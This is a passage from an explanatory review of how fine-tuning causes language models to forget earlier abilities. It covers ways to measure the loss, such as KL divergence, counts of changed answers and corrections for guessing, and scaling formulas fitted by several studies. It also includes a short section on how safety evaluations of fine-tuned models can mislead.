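Results for newer models are less uniform. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models with LoRA on harmless data and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers it labelled harmful for the version of each model that did best on its new task.

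| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Science questions, one-letter answers (ARC) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

Most of the changes are small, and some are improvements. The two highest figures are misleading. After training on ARC, Qwen3 4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter, the format it had learned in training, and Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. The low figure for Qwen3 4B after BoolQ may be just as unreliable, since a one-word answer could pass as safe.

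These percentages aren't refusal rates, because a model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it. They depend on when training stops, since harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and less common later. Kalajdzievski's single-epoch runs may therefore have ended near the worst point.

The choice of test matters as well. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one of the team's sets of requests and less safe on another. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to preserve refusals, reports a substantial loss of safety for the same model and dataset, also with LoRA. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) had already found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could shift the results considerably.

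Counting refusals directly can also mislead. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained small models on medical, legal and financial data, then searched for phrases such as "I cannot" in their answers to 200 harmful requests. Among the models with safety training, the share of requests not refused rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 10.3 at most. An earlier count had shown a collapse in one model's refusals, but the search had missed phrases that the model wrote with a curly apostrophe.

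Losses may be larger when a user persists over several turns. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety that uses multi-turn conversations, a medical version of Qwen3 32B scored 4.85, compared with 6.40 for the original, and a medical version of the 8B model scored 4.50, compared with 5.60.

### Losses of format and losses of knowledge

Training on mathematics or tagging mostly weakened the models' ability to follow instructions and answer in the requested format. Qwen2.5-1.5B almost never gave the bare letter it was asked for, but it still ranked the options nearly as well as before. Gemma scored zero because it did the wrong task. More aggressive training may also reduce knowledge. At five times the original learning rate, Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU accuracy fell to 35.7%, although that figure again depends on finding a letter in a long answer.

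The loss of refusals also looks like a change in behaviour. *DataShield* (2026) compares the activations of Llama 3 8B, the numbers its layers compute, before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable in the activations, but the activations associated with compliance grew stronger. The model could apparently still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more likely to comply with the harmful ones.

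The scores from Luo and colleagues are the most likely to reflect a loss of knowledge, because their software compares the probabilities of given answers, so a model can't fail by writing in the wrong format. MMLU is still poor evidence by itself, because a model that has come to favour one letter scores about 25% whatever it knows. The reasoning tests are better evidence, since several of them compare whole sentences or phrases rather than single letters. LLaMA's average on these tests fell from 58.7% to 40.4%, close to the 37% or so that guessing would give. A preference for one letter or a habit of writing long answers can't easily explain that drop.

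## How can the loss be measured?

Most studies of forgetting compare a model's average score on general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. That average can stay nearly the same even when the model gets many questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, because new correct answers offset the lost ones. Researchers can find these losses by counting the individual answers that changed, and they can detect smaller changes by comparing the model's output probabilities with those of the original. Every measure covers only the prompts it is run on, so developers still need to test the abilities their application depends on.

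| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | Mean score after fine-tuning minus mean score before | Losses offset by gains, and abilities outside the benchmarks |
| Test of one ability | The same subtraction on a single test | Losses in other abilities, or with other prompts |
| Loss on general text | Rise in the average of −log p(actual next token) | Changes that cancel between tokens, and failures to follow requests |
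| Distance from the original model | KL divergence or cross-entropy between the two models' predictions | Whether a change is for better or worse |
| Changed answers | Shares of questions that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right | Weakening that has not yet changed an answer |

### Averages over benchmarks

The measured loss depends heavily on which benchmarks are averaged. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 invented news articles. The model's scores changed as follows.

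| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| MATH-Hard (mathematics) | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 78.7 | 69.5 |

The average fell by 8.0 points over all seven benchmarks, but by 1.7 over the first four and 16.5 over the last three, so the reported loss depends heavily on which benchmarks a team uses. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which adapts models to technical reports from Panasonic, checks for forgetting with MMLU alone and could easily miss a loss like Qwen's on IFEval.

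Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a model tended to lose most on the benchmarks where instruction tuning and other late training had helped it most. Across the seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later drop was 0.83 to 0.98 in three of their four models and 0.56 in the fourth. Tests of a fine-tuned version of an instruction-tuned model should therefore cover the abilities that late training improved.

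Some studies keep gains from offsetting losses. *InstructReplay* (2026) counts every gain as zero:

forgetting = average of max(0, score before − score after)

It also reports the largest single decline. For the Qwen model above, the two figures would be 8.2 and 25.4. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) goes further by leaving out any benchmark that improved.

Both methods count some random noise as forgetting. Suppose a model has not changed, but chance shifts each benchmark score up or down, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The plain average change would be about zero. Counting gains as zero would give about 0.8 points of forgetting, and leaving out the improved benchmarks would give about 1.6.

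Tests of a single ability avoid this averaging, and they revealed the loss of translation controls, which general benchmarks had missed. Their results still depend on the prompt. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested base models after extra pretraining on code. When asked questions in a chat format without examples, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, largely because they buried their answers in code. The apparent loss was much smaller when the prompt included worked examples.

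### Loss on general text

Another approach is to run both models on ordinary text and compare their losses, with no questions or scoring rules. *MixSD* (2026) defines forgetting as

forgetting = loss after fine-tuning − loss before

where the text comes from the original model's own distribution. Other studies use pretraining data or earlier fine-tuning data.

This measure is also an average, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If one token's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.4 to 0.8, their product is 0.16 before and after, and the loss stays the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about compressed models, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. Random noise in the log-probabilities can leave the average loss unchanged even as the model's writing gets worse.

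An increase in loss may also be concentrated in certain examples. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on chemistry data and measured its loss on 50,000 instruction examples before and after training. The loss rose most on the examples the base model had predicted least well.

### Distance from the original model

Kalajdzievski measured forgetting on Wikipedia text with a cross-entropy. This is the ordinary language-modelling loss, except that the target is the token the original model predicts instead of the one in the text:

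forgetting = average of −log p₁(token predicted by the original model)

Here p₁ is the fine-tuned model's probability. The result is above zero even before fine-tuning, because the original model rarely gives its own prediction a probability of 1.

KL divergence compares all the probabilities and is zero if nothing has changed. With p₀ for the original model, its value at one position in the text is

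KL = sum over all tokens v of p₀(v) × log(p₀(v) ÷ p₁(v))

Researchers compute the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' next-word probabilities at each position, then average it over the text. Suppose the original model gives *Sie* (the formal German "you") a probability of 0.6 and *du* (the informal "you") 0.4, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is about 0.31, although both models prefer *Sie*. If the probabilities go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the preferred word changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008.

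Kalajdzievski gives three reasons for comparing a fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's instead of with the right answers. The original model may do badly on the test, which leaves the score little room to fall. Gains on some questions may hide losses on others. And the original model may already give the right token a low probability, which fine-tuning then hardly changes. But when the original model does badly, this comparison can also mislead, because swapping one wrong prediction for another increases the distance from the original without any loss of ability.

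KL values from different models or texts are hard to compare. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals and measured how often the most likely token changed. The share of changed tokens rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the ratio between the share and that square root varied fourfold across models and texts. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, came much closer to the share of changed tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05. This ratio may not hold for fine-tuned models, because compression disturbs a model much as random noise does, whereas fine-tuning pushes it in a particular direction.

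The choice of text also matters. If a model's predictions on old tasks have not changed, neither has its performance on them, but nobody can test every old task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, therefore measured the KL divergence on the new task and tested whether it predicts forgetting on other tasks. They trained a small image network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting between runs, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

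Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the same prediction with two models and two training sets. The correlations between KL divergence and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, but each used only six points, too few to confirm or rule out a relationship. A sharp rise in KL divergence on the training task is a reason to run more tests, but those tests are still needed when the rise is small.

### When gains hide losses

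Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 6,400 OpenOrca examples and tested it on the harder questions in ARC, a multiple-choice science test. Accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave a different answer from the original on 32.8% of the questions.

Kalajdzievski treats all of these as questions on which the model now succeeds or fails differently, but some may have gone from one wrong answer to another. Let *a* be the percentage that went from right to wrong, *b* from wrong to right, and *c* from wrong to a different wrong answer. Then

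a − b = 54.1 − 52.0 = 2.1

a + b + c = 32.8

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, but they do set limits.

| Case | Right to wrong (a) | Wrong to right (b) | Wrong to wrong (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible loss | 2.1 | 0 | 30.7 |
| Largest possible loss | 17.45 | 15.35 | 0 |
| Estimate from compressed models | 12.7 | 10.6 | 9.5 |

The last row uses a result from Dutta and colleagues, who found that counting changes from one wrong answer to another raised the number of changed answers on ARC by 41%. If the same was true here, the model's answers to about one question in eight went from right to wrong, six times the drop in accuracy. Fine-tuning may produce a different mix of changes, so this is a rough estimate.

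*Synthesis by Design* (2025) counted the answers that changed from right to wrong after fine-tuning. Qwen2 7B's score on a mathematics test fell 6.5 points, from 46.2% to 39.7%, after fine-tuning on generated data. About 9.1% of its answers had changed from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have changed from wrong to right.

Compressing a model often turns about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. The gap is usually smaller when the answer is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. In one compressed version of Llama 2 13B Chat, 14.4% of the wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 6.1% of the right ones.

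A model can change its answer after fine-tuning without having lost an ability. One reason is that its top two options may be close in probability. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that merely reordering the options changes some answers, mostly on questions where this gap is small. The model may have been right by chance before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards. It may also still give the right answer, but in a form that the scoring program can't parse. And if a model samples its answers at random, some will change even without fine-tuning.

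### Correcting for guesses

Harmon and colleagues count answers that change from right to wrong as forgetting, and answers that change from wrong to right as backward transfer, a term for the effect of new training on older abilities. They argue that gains and losses of facts don't cancel out, since learning one president's name doesn't make up for forgetting another's.

To correct for guessing, they assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. For each lucky guess there should then be *k* − 1 unlucky ones. If A₀ is the accuracy before training and A₁ the accuracy after, the share of lucky guesses before training is

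lucky guesses = (1 − A₀) ÷ (k − 1)

They multiply this by the share of wrong answers after training to estimate how many right-to-wrong changes come from chance:

chance changes = (1 − A₀) × (1 − A₁) ÷ (k − 1)

The formula for wrong-to-right changes gives the same number. Harmon and colleagues subtract it from both counts and replace any negative result with zero.

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions with four options each, and gets 700 right before fine-tuning and 660 after. 140 answers go from right to wrong, and 100 go from wrong to right.

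- Lucky guesses before: 0.30 ÷ 3 = 0.10, or 100 questions. The model therefore knew 600 answers.
- Chance changes: 0.10 × 0.34 = 0.034, or 34 questions.
- Corrected forgetting: 140 − 34 = 106 questions, or 10.6%.
- Corrected backward transfer: 100 − 34 = 66 questions, or 6.6%.

The model has lost 106 of the 600 answers it knew, nearly 18%, although its accuracy fell by only four points.

The correction can be too small. Suppose fine-tuning changes nothing, so the model still knows the same 600 answers and guesses again on the other 400. About 75 of the 100 guesses that were right the first time will now be wrong. The formula subtracts only 100 × 0.30 = 30, which leaves 45 questions, or 4.5%, as apparent forgetting. Real models probably repeat many of their guesses, which makes this error smaller. INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues believe had hardly changed from its original model,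 had a corrected forgetting rate of 1.3%.

### Results by type of training

The team used 12 benchmarks to compare nearly 30 published models with the models they came from. The table shows corrected percentages for some of the smaller models. Reasoning training here means either reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates, or SFT on worked reasoning.

| Training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
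|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
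| The same, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| The same, much data on code | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B lost almost as many correct answers in instruction tuning as it gained, so its average score barely changed. It gained most in mathematics (19.3% gained, 7.3% lost) and lost most in a category called culture (3.9% gained, 25.3% lost). Despite its broad name, the culture category contains only questions about sport and film recommendations.

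Reasoning training from a base model brought the largest gains, especially in mathematics and logic. When instruction-tuned models were given reasoning training with little data, forgetting fell with model size, from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion. With a lot of data, results varied widely, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained them. They suspect the code model's large loss is mainly a failure to follow instructions, because the model often put its answers inside Python code or gave a number instead of a letter.

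Overall, they found much less forgetting than they had expected from earlier studies. But the models come from different developers and differ in data, methods and starting points, so the table can't show that one type of training causes more forgetting than another. The prompts for the base models also included worked examples, while those for the other models usually did not, which may explain some of the changed answers.

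### A procedure for developers

A developer who wants to know what fine-tuning will cost a particular application can combine these measures.

1. **Test the original model first.** Save every answer, and run the tests twice. If the model samples its answers, the differences between the two runs show how many changes to expect from chance.
2. **Test each ability the application needs.** For a translation tool, these might include tone, required terms, and pronouns that depend on earlier sentences. Run each test with and without examples in the prompt, on short and long inputs, and with wordings that don't occur in the training data.
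3. **Train on several amounts of data with all other settings fixed**, for instance 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 examples. Give each amount its own complete run instead of saving models partway through a longer one, and add a run that repeats the 1,000 examples 16 times, to match the number of steps in the largest run.
4. **Repeat each run with several seeds**, the numbers that determine the order of the examples and other random choices. Three is a sensible minimum. If two amounts of data differ by less than the seeds do, the difference may be noise.
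5. **Count the changes in both directions.** With *a* answers going from right to wrong and *b* from wrong to right on a test of *n* questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(a + b) ÷ n. In the invented example it is √240 ÷ 1,000, or 1.5 points, so the four-point fall is probably real.
6. **Plot loss against gain.** Make one plot per ability, with each run as a point, the gain on the new task along one axis and the change in the old ability along the other. Shenfeld and colleagues compared training methods this way, using dozens of runs. If one run does better than another on both axes, the developer can discard the worse one.

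A single score can't replace the plot. *InstructReplay* also subtracts forgetting from the gain on the new task. A model that gains 40 points and loses 10 then gets the same score as one that gains 30 and loses none, but a company whose customers rely on the old ability would choose the second model.

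## How does the loss grow with the number of training examples?

More fine-tuning data usually causes more forgetting, but the forgetting grows more slowly than the data. In formulas fitted to small language models, ten times as much data makes the damage to general text prediction about 1.3 to 3 times as large, depending on the subject. Mixing in 1% of pretraining data removes at least half of the damage. These formulas don't predict when a model will stop following a request for an informal tone. Studies disagree about whether larger models forget less, and differences in learning rate may be part of the reason.

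### One translation dataset cut to three sizes

Stap and colleagues found that abilities tended to be weaker after training on more sentence pairs, but their dataset sizes were mostly stages of a single training run. Liu and Niehues (2025) tested the effect of dataset size more cleanly in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*. They cut one dataset to 12,000, 120,000 and 1.2 million sentences per language pair and trained on each version separately. The data, from a 2021 translation competition, paired English with Javanese, Malay and Tagalog. The tests covered translation directions missing from the training data, such as Javanese to Malay or English to Indonesian.

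| Sentences per language pair | Change in the untrained directions |
|---|---|
| 12,000 | Little change in most directions |
| 120,000 | Some losses, mainly in translation into Indonesian |
| 1.2 million | Severe losses |
| Full dataset (54 million pairs in total) | The most severe losses |

Liu and Niehues present these results as plots and don't fit a formula to them. The test doesn't separate the number of examples from the number of update steps. Training stopped when the loss on held-out translations had not improved for several checks in a row. A model can usually keep improving for longer on a large dataset, so training on the larger versions probably took more steps.

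The team had also compared the effects of training five models on two different datasets. Two were versions of M2M-124, a specialised translation model, with 175 and 615 million parameters. The other three were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3, with 8 billion. After training on 117,000 pairs in five other languages, most of the models forgot little. After training on the 54 million competition pairs, all of them forgot more, and some of M2M-124's BLEU scores fell almost to zero. The two datasets differ in languages and quality as well as size, so this comparison alone couldn't show that size caused the greater forgetting.

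A small dataset can still cause a severe loss. After training on the 117,000 pairs, Llama 3 8B used the right language 22.1% of the time when asked to translate between two languages other than English, such as German and Czech, down from 85.1% before training. Every German sentence in the training data came with an English translation, so the model had probably learned to answer German with English. When the team trained it on the same amount of data but wrote the instructions in the target language, it used the right language 82.0% of the time.

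Averages can hide losses even with the largest training set. After Qwen2.5 0.5B was trained on the full competition data, its average COMET score for translation into Indonesian rose slightly, from 64.0 to 65.3. The whole gain came from English to Indonesian, which rose from 71.6 to 80.9, probably because Indonesian is closely related to Malay. The published averages imply that the BLEU score for translation from the other three languages into Indonesian fell from about 6.7 to 2.7.

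### A formula based on training steps

Kalajdzievski took measurements throughout training and fitted formulas to them. The experiments used LoRA to train Llama 2 7B Chat for 260 steps, either on OpenOrca's instructions or on news articles, with six ranks from 8 to 256. Forgetting (the cross-entropy on Wikipedia text) fell close to a straight line when plotted against the loss on the fine-tuning data:

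OpenOrca: forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × fine-tuning loss

News: forgetting = 3.13 − 1.06 × fine-tuning loss

According to these lines, a model forgets more as it learns more and its fine-tuning loss falls. Each 0.1 reduction in this loss came with an increase in forgetting of about 0.17 on OpenOrca and 0.11 on news. The lines account for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97.4% on news. The number of trained parameters made little difference to forgetting beyond its effect on the fine-tuning loss. Kalajdzievski therefore concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters avoids forgetting, because both also reduce what the model learns.

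However, this relation depends on the learning rate. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, reached the same fine-tuning loss with less forgetting by lowering the rate.

The other formula predicts forgetting from the number of trained parameters, P, and the number of update steps, T:

forgetting = s − c × [(a/P)^α + (b/T)^β]^ρ

The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the data. As T grows, b/T shrinks, so the formula subtracts less from *s* and forgetting rises, though each additional step adds less than the one before. For a given number of trained parameters, forgetting approaches an upper limit of s − c × (a/P)^(αρ), and training more parameters raises this limit. The exponents were similar for the two datasets. On OpenOrca, α was 0.035, β was 0.147 and ρ was 7.7, and on the news dataset they were 0.046, 0.104 and 7.6.

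This formula fits slightly better than the straight line, accounting for 96.0% of the variation on OpenOrca and 97.7% on news. But it has seven constants, and a formula with that many can fit most smooth curves. Kalajdzievski left out the first 50 steps, so the fit covers only steps 50 to 260, which is too short a range to show whether forgetting levels off. The news data is also narrow for its size, because all 8,320 examples came from 100 articles.

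Kalajdzievski also tested the fitted curves on other training methods and very different numbers of trained parameters. In these cases, the straight line tended to underestimate forgetting, while the formula with P and T was more accurate.

### A formula based on dataset size

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple varied the amount of data directly in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025). They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fully fine-tuned them on 12 collections of text, including scientific papers, program code and emails. For each collection, they used five dataset sizes, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and mixed in five shares of pretraining data, from none to 5%. This made 1,500 runs in total.

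They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text, and fitted this formula to each collection:

loss after = loss before + A × D^β ÷ ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

- **D** is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens. The exponent β was between 0.10 and 0.48, so forgetting grows with the data but more slowly.
- **N** is the number of parameters in the model. It is in the denominator, so larger models forget less.
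- **p** is the share of pretraining data in the training mixture. B measures how strongly that data protects the model.
- **A** sets the overall size of the effect for a given collection.
- **E** is a constant of about 0.05 or 0.06. The team attributes it to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undid some of the benefit of the final, slow stage.

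The amount of fine-tuning data, D, affects forgetting by changing how long the model trains. The loss on held-out text from the fine-tuning collection first falls, as the model learns the subject, and then rises, as it memorises the examples. Bethune and colleagues always evaluated the model where this loss was lowest. With little data, memorisation sets in early, so the model reaches that point after few steps. With more data, the model keeps learning useful things for longer and takes more steps away from its original parameters before the loss reaches its minimum.

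### Working through the Europarl example

One of the collections is Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. Translation researchers often use it as paired sentences in two languages, but here the models trained on it as running text. The constants for Europarl are α = 0.74, β = 0.37, A = 1,043, B = 1,849 and E = 0.06.

For 30 million tokens and no pretraining data, the numerator is 1,043 × 30,000,000^0.37, or about 609,000. For the model with 1.27 billion parameters, the denominator is 1,270,000,000^0.74, or about 5.46 million, so the fraction is 0.11. For the model with 41 million parameters, the denominator is about 430,000, so the fraction is 1.42. The table gives the same calculation for smaller datasets, leaving out the constant E.

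| Fine-tuning tokens | 1.27 billion parameters | 41 million parameters | 41 million, with 1% pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 3 million | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 30 million | 0.11 | 1.42 | 0.16 |

Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the rise by 10^0.37, or about 2.3, while a tenfold increase in model size divides it by 10^0.74, or about 5.5. Since 0.74 is twice 0.37, a model ten times as large could train on a hundred times as much of this text with the same predicted rise.

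A rise of 1.42 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls, on average, to about 24% of what it was. A rise of 0.11 leaves it at 89%. (These are geometric averages, because the loss is a logarithm.)

When pretraining data makes up 1% of the mixture, 1 + B × p is 1 + 1,849 × 0.01 = 19.49. In the formula, this has the same effect as increasing the model's size about 19 times, from 41 million to 800 million parameters, and it lowers the predicted rise from 1.42 to 0.16.

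The growth rate and the benefit of pretraining data both vary widely between collections. The next table gives the predicted rise for the smallest model after training on 30 million tokens, again without E.

| Collection | Effect of ten times the data | Rise, no pretraining data | Rise, 1% pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | × 2.8 | 1.76 | 0.06 |
| Europarl | × 2.3 | 1.42 | 0.16 |
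| Program code (GitHub) | × 2.1 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| English Wikipedia | × 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Mathematics problems are the least similar to the web text used in pretraining, and Wikipedia is much more similar. Training on unfamiliar text causes more forgetting, and pretraining data reduces it most when the text is unfamiliar. The published constants are rounded to two decimal places, so the calculated rises could be off by up to about a fifth.

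In these runs, the pretraining data barely affected how well the models learned the new subject, and little of it was needed. In one run with a 1% share, the model reached its best point after about 1,800 steps, having seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens without repeats. When the team repeated a small set of pretraining tokens many times during a long run, the model began to memorise them and they protected it less.

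### How accurate is the formula?

The formula's average error was 0.49% across the 12 collections and 0.85% for Europarl. These are percentages of the total loss after fine-tuning, most of which was there before. If the total loss is 3, for instance, an error of 0.85% is about 0.026, nearly a quarter of the 0.11 increase predicted for the largest model on 30 million tokens. The formula therefore predicts the final loss very precisely but the amount of forgetting less precisely, especially when there is little forgetting.

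The formula also worked outside the range used to fit it. Bethune and colleagues fitted it to models with up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, then predicted the results for the two larger models and the two larger datasets with an average error of 0.83%. A developer could save time by fitting the formula to small runs, since the largest of these took less than 30 minutes on four GPUs, while the largest model took up to seven hours on eight.

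For very long training, the power of D from Bethune and colleagues keeps growing without limit, while Kalajdzievski's formula with P and T levels off. Neither experiment ran long enough to show which is right. The experiments also differed in method, with Kalajdzievski using LoRA and Bethune and colleagues updating every parameter.

### New examples or more steps?

In both formulas, more data goes together with more update steps. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. It compares repeating a small set of long worked solutions over many epochs with training on more distinct solutions, using the same amount of computation. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, lost accuracy on MMLU either way, but lost less when the examples were repeated.

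So distinct examples seem to cause more forgetting than the extra steps alone would. One possible reason is that the gradients shrink once a model can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly. Further steps on those examples then barely change the parameters, whereas steps on new examples continue to change them.

Joshi and colleagues also found that models can be trained for more steps without increasing forgetting. They kept the number of epochs fixed and made the batches smaller, so that the same examples produced more updates. As long as the learning rate stayed below the level at which severe forgetting began, the models learned the new task at least as well as with larger batches and did not forget more.

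### Question answering that peaked at 240 examples

Some abilities get worse after fine-tuning on fewer than 2,000 examples. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained five Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models to answer factual questions from memory. The training questions covered ten topics about places, such as which country a town is in. Accuracy rose as the dataset grew from 60 to 240 examples, but in many cases it was lower after 1,920 examples than after 240.

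The result depended on which facts the model was trained on. Before training, the team prompted each model 210 times per fact, using 21 wordings, and grouped the facts by how often the model completed them correctly. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after training on facts from each group.

| How often the original model was right about the training facts | Same topics: 240 → 1,920 examples | Other topics: 240 → 1,920 examples |
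|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 → 45.0 | 52.4 → 49.4 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 → 52.4 | 51.7 → 52.4 |
| 25% to 50% | 59.3 → 58.8 | 55.4 → 54.0 |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1 → 57.7 | 55.2 → 53.8 |
| More than 75% | 54.0 → 55.2 | 50.7 → 51.7 |

In the last row, where the model already knew the facts well, 1,920 examples gave better results than 240 on both sets of topics. This contradicts Ye and colleagues' conclusion that 240 examples are best whatever the training data. The large drop occurred with facts the model didn't know, and was 8.9 points on the same topics, averaged over repeated runs. The paper's headline figure of 14% is higher because it compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 partly known ones, so it combines the effects of more data and different data.

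These scores compare fine-tuned models with one another, so they don't directly measure loss from the original model. But accuracy on the test facts that the original model knew best does point to forgetting, since it was 93.2% after training on 1,920 well-known facts and only 83.5% after training on 1,920 unknown ones. The KL divergence from the original model fits this pattern too. It fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, which the team attributes to unstable training on very small datasets, and then rose, most steeply with little-known facts.

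Training on 240 examples is not a general recommendation. At a batch size of 8, that is only 30 update steps, and the Llama 2 models scored best at other dataset sizes. For a developer, whether the training answers contain facts the model doesn't know may matter more than the number of examples.

### Do larger models forget less?

Two studies, one by Bethune and colleagues and one by Liu and Niehues, found that larger models forget less. After training on the 54 million competition pairs, the small M2M-124 dropped from 60.5 to 53.0 COMET on new combinations of the training languages, such as Javanese to Malay, while the larger version improved. Marek and colleagues explain such results by spare capacity. Earlier studies estimated that a model can store only two to four bits of information per parameter. A small model trained on a lot of text has little room left, so it has to overwrite old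 information to learn something new.

Marek and colleagues tested how model size and the length of pretraining affect forgetting, using models of up to 46 million parameters. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. When they kept the size at 6 million parameters and pretrained for longer, the model forgot more.

Two studies of larger models found the opposite. In one, by Luo and colleagues, the final MMLU scores were too close to guessing to settle the question. On their reading comprehension test, the average relative loss rose from 18.0% at 1.1 billion parameters to 27.6% at 3 billion, then fell slightly to 26.8% at 7.1 billion, so there is no steady trend there either.

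Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, provide stronger evidence. They used LoRA to train four sizes of Qwen2.5 Instruct on the same five kinds of task that Luo and colleagues used, with 1,000 examples per task. The table shows average scores across six general benchmarks and the gain on the new tasks. They scored the new tasks by how closely an answer's meaning matches the reference answer.

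| Model | Benchmarks before | Benchmarks after | Points lost | Relative loss | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.1 | 38.8 | 9.3 | 19.2% | 2.3 |
| 3B | 58.4 | 44.0 | 14.4 | 24.7% | 2.1 |
| 7B | 66.2 | 49.1 | 17.1 | 25.9% | 2.6 |
| 14B | 68.3 | 47.4 | 20.9 | 30.6% | 2.9 |

After fine-tuning, the 14B model scored lower than the 1.5B model had before fine-tuning. The larger models started with higher scores and lost a larger fraction of them. Kalajdzievski suggested that larger models forget more because they learn the new data better. That can explain only part of this result, because the 14B model gained about a quarter more than the 1.5B model on the new tasks but lost more than twice as much on the benchmarks.

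Spare capacity can't easily explain it either. If all sizes of a model train on a similar amount of text, the largest has the most spare capacity left, so it should forget the least.

Differences in learning rate may explain some of the disagreement. Riemer and colleagues chose their rate in early trials with the 3B model and used it for every size, so it may have been too high for the 14B model. Liu and Niehues fully fine-tuned the 7B Qwen2.5 model at a fifth of the rate they used for the 0.5B model, because training was unstable at higher rates. They found that the 7B model forgot less. Bethune and colleagues also used a lower rate for their two largest models.

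But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Both M2M-124 models used the same learning rate, and the larger one still forgot less. The three smallest models from Bethune and colleagues also shared a rate, and a formula fitted only to them predicted the larger ones well.

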